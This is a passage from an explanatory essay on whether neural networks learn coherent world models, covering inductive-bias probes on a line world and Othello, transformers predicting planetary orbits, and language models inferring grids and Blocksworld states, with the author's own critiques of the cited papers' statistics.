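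The raw scores are awkward to read because a network that sorts histories perfectly by state has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only about 0.5, since two coin flips agree half the time. The paper therefore rescales both scores. Its appendix describes 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, but also describes larger values as better. The caption of the results table lists 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative, which is almost certainly right. The natural rescaling would be 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, which turns the example's scores into 0.5 and 0.75.

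Even then, neither score means much alone. For example, a network that flips a new coin for every history gets a perfect D-IB.

### Pretrained and untrained networks

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on five kinds of network. Two were recurrent networks, a basic one and an LSTM, which is better at keeping information over long sequences. Two others, Mamba and Mamba-2, were state-space models, which also carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. The fifth was a 12-layer transformer. Each arrow in the table goes from a network fine-tuned from random weights to one that first trained on next-token prediction:

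| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
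| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

After pretraining, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

The transformer's results on the line are poor for such a simple world. With the natural rescaling, an R-IB of 0.483 means that two histories ending at the same position got the same label only about 74% of the time. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because 100 examples cover five positions many times over. The transformer also did worse than the other networks on shorter lines. That fits the idea that carrying a running summary forward makes a network more likely to organize histories by state, though five architectures are a small sample.

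In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. Taken at face value, these results mean that learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer slightly worse at learning functions of the board.

I'd be careful with that conclusion.

Othello disks never leave the board, so two histories that reach the same board must have used the same squares, perhaps in a different order. A network that recorded only which squares were taken would get a perfect R-IB without tracking any flips. To make this shortcut less useful, Vafa and colleagues took 210 ten-move openings that lead to the same board and used every prefix of them as an input. But prefixes of different lengths use different numbers of squares, so the shortcut can still distinguish many of the states. That may be why even the untrained transformer scored well. The Othello scores also cover only the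 first ten moves of a game, before most of the complicated flipping starts.

### Next-token coarsening

A pretrained network that doesn't sort histories by their true state might sort them by something cruder. Vafa and colleagues suggest *next-token coarsening*, which groups different states that allow the same legal next moves. On the line, this leaves three groups: position 1, position 5, and positions 2, 3 and 4 together. The same kind of grouping limits the damage from slips in the taxi model.

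The paper's first piece of evidence comes from splitting D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. If coarsening occurs, the first part should be lower, and it was for all five networks in both worlds. The pretrained transformer scored 0.626 on the first part and 0.710 on the second in the line world, and 0.458 and 0.625 in Othello. A network that completely merged states with the same legal moves would score 0 on the first part, so these results show at most a tendency toward coarsening.

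On the line, the distance between positions could be a simpler explanation for the gap. Positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves and are also neighbors. Pairs with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that represents position slightly imprecisely would confuse nearby positions more often and produce the same gap. A better test would compare only adjacent pairs, such as 1 and 2 against 2 and 3.

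The second line of evidence comes from fine-tuning Othello networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but still implied exactly the right legal moves. The network seems to have coarsened its representation of the board, keeping just enough to predict the next move. But many disks have no effect on the legal moves at a given point in the game, so even random mistakes would often leave those moves unchanged. The match is evidence of coarsening only if it occurs more often than it would with random mistakes.

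In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) tested the idea more directly. They trained a six-layer transformer on Othello and called an occupied square useful if flipping its disk would change the legal moves. Linear probes decoded useful squares better than useless ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

They also traced the sources of the training signal for each kind of square. The part that comes from predicting the next move strengthened the representation of useful squares but had no clear effect on useless ones. Useless squares still got some signal in two other ways. Attention at later moves can use earlier activations, so it helps to store information about a disk before it matters. The network also uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns about tracking a square when it matters carries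 over to moves when it doesn't.

This supports a milder version of coarsening, in which the network represents irrelevant disks less well but doesn't discard them. The analysis of the training signal covered one training run and only the 16 central squares.

### Who has more disks?

A state representation that is good enough for predicting legal moves can fail on a new task. If a network merges positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line, it can't learn whether the position is even. In Othello, suppose black has 20 disks and white has 19, and flipping one black disk to white wouldn't change the legal moves. The flip would put white ahead by 20 to 19, so a network that treats the two boards as the same will be wrong about who is ahead on one of them.

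Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their Othello networks on three tasks of this kind: which color has more disks, whether black has more disks in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more disks than white along the edges. The table gives accuracy in percent, again without and with pretraining:

| Network | More disks | Top or bottom half | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent | 75.5 → 79.2 | 80.6 → 85.6 | 81.6 → 96.4 |
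| LSTM | 78.6 → 90.1 | 86.4 → 92.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4 → 95.6 | 85.5 → 96.5 | 96.7 → 99.6 |
| Mamba | 81.6 → 93.7 | 88.8 → 93.1 | 95.2 → 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 → 97.0 | 89.1 → 97.6 | 96.9 → 99.5 |

Pretraining helped every network on every task. It cut the transformer's errors on the disk-counting task from 24.6% to 4.4%, even though it hadn't improved either of the transformer's Othello scores on the inductive bias probe. Much of what the transformer learned about the board from predicting moves was useful for counting disks.

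The paper reports that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but it gives these correlations without signs. It combines the two scores into one ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which should be higher for better networks. Across the ten rows of published scores, the correlation between this ratio and accuracy is −0.48 for counting disks, −0.65 for the two halves and −0.96 for the edges. These correlations match the paper's in size, but they are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse.

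The untrained recurrent network accounts for much of the −0.96 correlation. Its D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, and no other network has a ratio above 5. Without it, the correlation for the edges shrinks to about −0.43, but those for counting disks (−0.55) and the two halves (−0.49) are still clearly negative. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy (0.53 to 0.77), while D-IB alone correlates negatively (about −0.7 on each task), probably because erratic answers raise D-IB. So there is some evidence that networks transfer better when they respect state, but the combined score doesn't support the paper's claim.

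### What a low score means

The probe's random labels may explain why its results differ so much from those of the transfer tasks. Suppose a network stores its position on the line perfectly, as a single number. There are 32 ways to label five positions with 0s and 1s, and a cutoff on the stored number can produce only 10 of them. For the other 22, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, fine-tuning has to learn a more complex function of the position. A network could therefore represent the state accurately and still do poorly on the probe. Comparing numbers of disks is much closer to a simple sum over the board, which is easy to compute from a good linear representation.

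In the general version of the probe, the tester can restrict the labels to a chosen family of functions, such as smooth ones. For the line and Othello, Vafa and colleagues allowed every function of state.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. In Othello, increasing the number of labeled examples from 10 to 500 lowered the pretrained transformer's R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised its D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853. Increasing the number of training steps from 50 to 500 changed neither score by more than 0.01.

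In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that fine-tuning can change the representation it is supposed to measure. They prefer to freeze the network and train only a linear readout. When they repeated the planetary-orbit experiment from the 2025 paper this way, the readout's force estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning.

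Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks of other designs that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova. A frozen readout's estimates of the gas's internal energy were off by about 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to about 18%, although results varied widely. The networks must therefore have learned much of what they needed during the test.

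Vafa and colleagues can reasonably reply that they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, and fine-tuning is part of how it learns. Someone whose fine-tuned model predicts badly is no better off because the original activations contained the answer. But a low score then describes the network and the fine-tuning procedure together, so it can't establish that the state was missing before fine-tuning began. To test this on the line, one could freeze the transformer and train a small nonlinear readout on the same 100 labels. If the readout respected state much better, the fine-tuning procedure would be the more likely cause of the low score.

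### Adding new cities to a learned map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that a network can represent its world well and still fail to use that representation when learning something new. The world in this study is a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with a random ID number. Small transformers trained on up to seven kinds of question about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another. The training data included the ID numbers and the answers, but not the cities' coordinates.

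The kinds of question used in training affected how the networks arranged the cities. Training on distances alone produced thin threads, while training on angles produced something like a flat sheet. A linear probe could recover coordinates from both. Networks trained on two kinds of question had arrangements more similar to each other than networks trained on one, even when they shared no kind of question. In the network trained on all seven, the activations plotted along their two main directions of variation already looked like a map of the world.

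Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 questions of one kind involving these cities. The fine-tuning data also included some of the old questions, so that the network could still answer them. If the network added the new cities to its map, it should have been able to answer the other six kinds of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles improved its answers to all six kinds, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions about the new cities.

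The distance questions contained enough information to place the new cities. Distances to three known cities that aren't in a line fix a point on a flat map, and the data included about 1,000 questions per new city. The new cities' location wasn't the problem either, because a network that had Atlantis in its original training data placed it as accurately as any other city.

Distance questions even did harm when combined with other question types. Park fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of types and expected each pair to do about as well as the better of its two members, but pairs that included distance generally did worse. A linear probe trained on ordinary cities also misplaced the new cities by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning data included distances. The network had apparently represented the new cities differently from ordinary ones.

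Park describes this as a difference between the forward pass and the backward pass. A network may use one shared map to answer questions, but the updates it gets from new examples don't have to go through that map. The batch size used in fine-tuning also matters. Increasing it from 128 to 512 made the network noticeably worse on both the new questions and the old ones.

Adding new places is different from learning a new function of familiar states, so Park's result doesn't directly explain the transformer's scores on the line or in Othello. But it does make poor results after fine-tuning weaker evidence of a bad map. Park's networks had only six layers, though a version twice as wide had the same trouble with distances. The cause is still unknown. Park suggests that a task tends to cause such harm if training on it alone produces an unusual arrangement, but distance was the only clear example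 among the seven tasks.

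## Planetary orbits: accurate positions and a wrong law of force

Random labels are a convenient way to test how a network organizes its inputs, but a physics problem is a more natural test. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's mechanics.

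### Predicting simulated orbits

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets that don't affect one another. The sequences list the x and y coordinates of every body, every week in half of them and every six months in the rest. Coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), a range the researchers divided into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU or roughly 2 million kilometers wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position as a pair of bins.

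The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A high score is easy to get here because planets often move very little between observations. Going by the paper's error figures, repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's. When it predicted 100 steps ahead and had to rely on its own earlier predictions, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

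### Force and the Newtonian state

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses of the bodies and their positions and velocities relative to each other. Together these determine the rest of the orbit. The force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force pulls the planet straight toward the star. It doesn't depend on velocity, and you can calculate it from the state in one line, so a network that organizes orbits by their Newtonian state should need only a few examples to learn it.

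Most of the simulated planets are so light that their mass has almost no effect on their orbits. Two planets can follow the same path even if one is 1,000 times heavier, but the force on the heavier one is 1,000 times stronger. A model could therefore predict positions perfectly without representing a planet's mass, and Vafa and colleagues had to account for this when designing their force tests.

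### Fine-tuning on force

The researchers first fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, or at most about ten points per orbit. They scaled the forces so that the strongest in each orbit had magnitude 1, which cancels out the masses. The transformer still predicted the forces poorly.

This failure has little to do with the inverse-square law. Most of these orbits are nearly circular, and on a circular orbit the scaled force is a vector of length 1 pointing at the Sun, whatever the law of gravity is. The network could have done reasonably well just by getting the Sun's direction right.

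The second test used the strength of the force in 10,000 single-planet systems. The training data included two labeled points from every test orbit to make up for the missing masses. One labeled point is enough to work out the force anywhere else on the same orbit, because the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

They then ran a *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine m₁, m₂ and r using addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, including these two:

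| Source of the forces | Formula |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
| Transformer, first sample | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, second sample | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Control with the true state, all five samples | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |

The control was a simple program that estimated the force at each new point from the two labeled points with the most similar true states. Its success shows that the labels were sufficient and that the search can find the right law when the predictions are good. Unlike the transformer, though, the program had the masses as inputs.

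The second formula doesn't contain the distance, and neither do two of the three left out of the table. The results are good evidence that the transformer's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample, but the results aren't good evidence for that. All five samples came from the same set of test orbits, and if no short formula fits the predictions well, the search may return a different poor fit each time.

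The researchers trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in a pair move visibly, so their masses can be inferred from their positions. Symbolic regression still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, so missing information about the masses can't be the whole explanation.

(They also gave 450 points from each of five orbits to three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten force values per orbit and no hint that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models date from 2025, so the result says little about current ones.)

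### Bins that scatter nearby positions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the bins. The transformer represents each bin by its own vector of 768 numbers, which starts out random. It therefore has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

They took the model that Vafa and colleagues released and looked for a direction along which the vectors line up in the order of their bins. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates. If all bins count equally, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When they plotted a circular orbit this way, it broke up into four fuzzy clusters.

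They then studied the effect of the number of bins in a simpler setting, with small transformers trained on points from sine waves. If D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins, their results fit the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

The left side is the share of the variation in position that the best direction misses. With 10,000 training tokens, 128 bins give a share of 0.008, so R² is about 0.99. With 1,024 bins, the share is 0.13 and R² is about 0.87. Eight times as many bins make this share about 16 times as large, because each bin appears less often in the training data. Making up for this would take about 11 times as much data.

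However, the formula doesn't explain the released model. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion training tokens, it predicts a missing share of about one in ten million, but the actual share is 14%. Liu and colleagues did find that the gains slow down markedly on large datasets, and that using fewer bins helped much more than using longer vectors. But fewer bins also make positions coarser. If you divide 100 AU into 128 bins, each one is about as wide as Mercury's entire orbit.

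They call a poor spatial map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity, since the force depends on distance. That seems too strong. Each token still identifies its bin exactly, and the later layers must be able to compute the planet's position, or the model couldn't predict the next one so well. They may store the position in a form that a linear fit to the first layer's vectors doesn't capture. Internò and colleagues also got good force estimates from a frozen network, which suggests that much of the information was there.

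The scattered bins are a plausible reason why *fine-tuning* went badly. If neighboring bins have unrelated vectors, the network can learn little from a force label at one position about the force at nearby positions, so ten labels won't help much.

### Continuous coordinates and noisy histories

A network can also take coordinates as plain numbers and predict the next ones by minimizing the squared error. Nearby positions are then automatically similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better.

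Liu and colleagues explain that when a network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of its next input, so small errors grow until the planet crashes into the star or flies off into space. Bins limit this growth because the network must choose from a fixed list of positions.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training but keep the true next position as the target:

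loss = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, f is the network, each ε is a random draw from a normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. Training with noise teaches the network to return to the right orbit from a slightly wrong history. A moderate σ of 0.1 worked best for orbits with a typical radius of 0.5 to 2 units. Continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size when the noise was well chosen, but the best binned models won on large datasets when there was no noise, which is consistent with what Vafa and colleagues found.

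### A hundred past positions or two

Even with these changes, the network's internal representation was not organized around force. Its input included up to 100 past positions, so it could fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did.

Newton's laws need much less history. For a short time step Δt and a star of mass M at the origin, they give approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − GM Δt² rᵢ / ‖rᵢ‖³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last one adds the star's pull. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network that received only the last two positions. Many ellipses pass through any two points, so the network couldn't predict the next position just by extending the curve.

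They used linear probes to look for force and for the shape of the ellipse (the lengths of its axes, and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is). The table gives the approximate R² at the best layer:

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

In between, longer histories steadily made the network more Keplerian and less Newtonian, so its representation of force got worse. They also made its orbit predictions more accurate, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

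Yang (2026), in *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, found the same preference for ellipses in a transformer given 100 past positions. Adding features from a graph network, which is built to compute interactions between pairs of bodies, shrank the gap between the ellipse and force scores from 0.273 to 0.115. The transformer made little use of the graph network when it was only an optional side channel.

The force score is less surprising than it looks. Rearranging the equation above gives the star's pull as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any network that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next. This approximation is accurate only for short time steps, and the tightest orbits in the dataset take just 11 steps, so it may not account for a score as high as 0.999.

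It also isn't clear that these networks use the force or the ellipse to make their predictions. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict motion under an inverse-square force and could read the orbit's energy from its activations with an R² of 0.80. For a star of fixed mass, the energy determines the length of the ellipse. But when they replaced the energy signal with one from another orbit, the changes in the prediction were almost uncorrelated with the changes in energy (−0.02). Their network received the full state as input, so the energy was less useful to it than it would be to a network given only positions. The long-history network may well use its ellipse, but confirming this would require editing the ellipse in its activations and measuring how the predictions change.

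### How much the repair builds in

The repair doesn't carry over directly to the original problem, because Liu and colleagues used a single star mass and a single time step. In the original data the star's mass varied, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the star pulls on a planet, since two give only the planet's velocity.

Restricting the network to two positions also builds in the assumption that the present position and velocity are all the history that matters. Earlier work assumed more. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of real orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation by symbolic regression, but Vafa and colleagues point out that the network's design already imposed Newton's laws of motion. Liu and colleagues' result is more limited, because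 their probe succeeded but did not produce a formula.

They didn't repeat the force fine-tuning either, but *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on transformers that still used 7,000 bins. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the ordinary version's predicted force arrows had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true directions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Predicting each planet's movement relative to its star raised this to 0.37, and also training the network to predict how its own representation of a planet changes over time raised it to 0.54. But the combined error in direction and strength, pooled over all orbits, rose from 0.45 to 0.66, and each version was trained only once.

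Christou and colleagues also tried frozen readouts of acceleration on four of their improved networks, but the readouts did little better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Internò and colleagues. Christou and colleagues trained on only 100,000 orbits, which may partly explain the difference.

### Kepler's state and Newton's

A network that fits ellipses can still be coherent. For a planet orbiting a star of known mass, the position and velocity determine the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel, and those in turn determine the position and velocity. Kepler's description, which uses the ellipse, and Newton's, which uses position and velocity, therefore group histories in the same way. Kepler's also has a simple update rule, because the ellipse stays fixed and the planet moves along it so that the line to the star sweeps out equal areas in equal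 times.

A fixed ellipse and Newton's law give different predictions when something disturbs the orbit. A heavy second planet would keep changing the first one's ellipse, so predictions from a fixed ellipse would be wrong, while Newton's law would still apply once you added the second planet's pull. The planets in the data of Vafa and colleagues don't affect each other, so training did little to favor Newton's description. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the repair, that "world models are not unique" and suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting ellipses fails.

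The post also describes the original transformer as having learned Kepler's laws. That may be true, but the evidence comes from smaller networks with continuous coordinates. Liu and colleagues report only one probe of the original model, and it showed that the model's bins were out of order.

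## Language models: states learned from a prompt and states used in plans

Most of the networks described so far learned a single small world from their training data. A pretrained language model also has to work out the state of a new situation, such as a seating plan or a stack of blocks, from a description in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The same gaps between good answers and coherent state representations appear in these models, although some have narrowed in the newest ones.

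### Three people and three seats

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about three people and three seats. Each clue rules out some seating arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that still fit. If the seats are in a row, "B is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from C" leave the same two arrangements, so the same further clues are possible after either clue.

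The researchers couldn't get token probabilities from these models, so they asked each model whether a further clue was still possible and let it reason step by step. To test compression, they tried the same five further clues after each of two prefixes that led to the same state. A model failed if it accepted any of the five clues after one prefix but rejected it after the other.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
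|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% on compression, but their own table gives the larger Qwen model 53%.)

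GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one arrangement, yet its compression score was 0.21. This score makes its performance look worse than it was, because each test combines ten judgments. If GPT-4 got each judgment right 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would score about 0.21. Its distinction recall of 0.56 would correspond to about 75% accuracy per judgment. So GPT-4 may have had a rough idea of which arrangements the clues still allowed, with frequent mistakes. That is still poor performance for a world with six possible arrangements.

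### A hidden grid of words

The seating test only covers answers. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, also examined activations. They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a square grid, took a random walk between neighboring words, and gave a model the list of words visited. The usual meanings of the words don't help, so the model can learn the layout only from the prompt. They also arranged words along a line and, for that layout, gave the model random pairs of neighbors.

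The models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. For each word i, the researchers averaged the activations from its recent appearances to get a vector hᵢ. They then used two measures of how closely these vectors matched the grid. *Dirichlet energy* compares the distances between neighbors with the distances between all pairs:

E = Σ_neighbors ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ_all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

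*Distance correlation* is the correlation between the distance separating two vectors and the number of grid steps separating their words. If a model is learning the grid, the energy falls and the correlation rises. Both generally happened as the walk got longer, consistent with a 2025 study by Park and others, but the pattern later faded in some cases.

### Predicting now or a few tokens later

The researchers then asked the model for the next word of the walk and counted any neighbor of the last word as correct. In the *prefilled* condition, the walk was part of the model's unfinished reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the *instruction* condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to answer in a new reply, which began a few formatting tokens later.

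The models did well in the prefilled condition and struggled in the instruction condition. Weaker representations can't explain the difference, because both measures were about equally good in the two conditions. A walk of 1,500 tokens didn't help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely *inert*, meaning researchers can decode them but the model doesn't use them to respond.

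This experiment is weak evidence about the map, because the task doesn't require one. A model can find an earlier appearance of the last word and copy whatever came after it. Success in the prefilled condition may therefore come from copying, and failure in the instruction condition may mean that the copying broke down.

### Adaptive world modeling

Their second task, *adaptive world modeling*, is harder to solve by copying. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule such as "two steps down", each pairing a word with the one two places below it. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. Words two steps apart never follow each other in the walk, so the model can't answer by copying a word that came right after the new word there.

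The open models reached about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid, both for one step down and for two. For the one-step rule, a model could guess a random neighbor of the word in question, which would give these scores:

| Arrangement | Score from guessing a neighbor |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 31.2% |

The paper gives no baseline for the two-step rule, but one is easy to calculate for the 4 × 4 grid. The six examples in the prompt use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses another. The answer must be one of the remaining three, so guessing an unused word would also be right a third of the time. A score of 40% is therefore little evidence that a model used the grid for either rule.

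When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some of the same models scored above 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so they could often learn the rule from examples if they didn't have to infer the grid from a walk. The activations also reflected the grid less well when a word appeared in the examples than when it appeared in the walk, so the models weren't using the representation they had formed during the walk when they needed it for the examples.

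The transformer's design may be part of the cause. If a model computes a word's position at layer 30, later tokens can read it only from layer 31 onward, which may leave too few layers to infer a rule and apply it. Lepori and colleagues suggest making this information available to earlier layers, but they haven't tested that on this task.

### Signs that models do use the map

Later work suggests that "inert" is too strong. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave language models random walks that mixed two competing graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the activations represented both graphs along separate directions. Steering the activations from one graph toward the other moved the predictions in the expected direction, while control edits of the same size did not. The researchers conclude that the models infer the graph and copy recent transitions in parallel.

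They also copied late-layer activations from one run into another, which transferred the preference for a graph almost completely. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because late-layer activations may already contain the prediction.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt that gets models to use the map. The prompt starts with solved examples from other worlds, which have the same graph but different words at each point. To check that the map matters, the researchers remove the graph information from the activations and compare the damage with the damage from removing an unrelated part of the same size. Lepori and colleagues had tried solved examples without success, but their examples kept every word in the same place. Changing the words may make it clearer that the walk and the task belong together.

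### Reasoning models on the hidden grid

Lepori and colleagues also tested four models from 2025 that write out long reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Many of them did much better than the open models on lines of words, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models did essentially perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates, so the rule wasn't the obstacle.

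When a walk came from a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid, the Gemini models usually identified the grid's size. An answer counted as correct if it gave the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. Giving the models the grid's size and the general form of the rule improved their scores, but not to 100%.

More reasoning didn't always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse, but turning off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much better. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may rely on its activations when it can't write out its reasoning, and that the reasoning it does write may be wrong.

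### Planners that recognize valid actions

A language model can also learn about a world through fine-tuning instead of from a prompt. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B in two domains. In Blocksworld, an arm moves three to five blocks, one at a time, to build a given stack. In their simplified version of Logistics, an airplane carries three or four packages between cities. A state is a list of facts, such as "the arm is empty" or "block 1 is on block 2". Each training example included the goal, the starting state and a list of actions, but not the states in between.

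They compared equal numbers of three kinds of training plan. *Optimal* plans came from a standard planning program. *Random-walk* plans consisted of random valid actions, with the final state used as the goal. The third kind was also random but never revisited a state. All the resulting models reached the goal in 97% to 100% of new problems of the same size.

To study the models' state, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step and appended every possible next action, valid or not. From the middle layers onward, a linear probe on the activations could separate valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, whatever the training plans. (The paper doesn't report the same probe on the original Gemma, so it isn't clear how much of this came from fine-tuning.)

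Probes for single facts could perfectly decode whether the arm was empty, but not which block was on which. Yet a model needs this information to determine whether it can lift block 1 off block 2. It may look up such a fact only when an action depends on it, instead of keeping the whole state available at every token. The probes may also have done poorly because most of these facts are false most of the time.

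The output probabilities were much less accurate than the validity probe. The table gives the percentage of test plans in which a model ranked every valid next action above every invalid one:

| Domain | Random walks | Random, no repeated states | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 80 | 36 | 9 |
| Logistics | 82 | 33 | 4 |

Emami and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models' internals contain more than their outputs reveal. But like the championship Othello network, the models trained on optimal plans and on walks without repeats may simply have learned to avoid valid actions that were missing from their training. Walks without repeats, for example, never undo a move.

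Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, point out that a probe can succeed where the model fails even if the information wasn't lost before the output. Suppose a model picks the higher-scoring of two answers. It always gives the first a score of 0, and gives the second −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model is wrong whenever the second answer is correct, but a decoder could still recover the right answer from the second score. When they trained decoders on the activations and on the output scores of a small model, Pythia 1.4B, the activation decoders were not clearly better on the fully trained model's errors.

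### Valid plans that go nowhere

Emami and colleagues then gave their Blocksworld models problems with six to ten blocks, more than in training:

| Training plans | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 | Goal reached, 10 | Valid plan, 6 blocks | Valid plan, 8 | Valid plan, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Random, no repeated states | 53% | 6% | 0% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
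| Optimal plans | 59% | 14% | 6% | 64% | 23% | 10% |

The model trained on ordinary random walks had ranked valid actions best, and it also wrote the most valid plans, but it never reached a goal. Its training walks were short and often doubled back, so it may not have learned to work toward a distant goal. The taxi model behaved similarly when researchers removed its compass.

The validity probe stayed accurate on these larger problems for all three models. Emami and colleagues never edited the activations, so it's unknown whether the models use this information when they plan.

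### Writing the state down

Written reasoning could keep a transformer from running out of layers over a long series of updates. If the model writes the state out as text, it can read that text in at the bottom layer and have all its layers available for the next update. This helps only if the model keeps the written state accurate and uses it.

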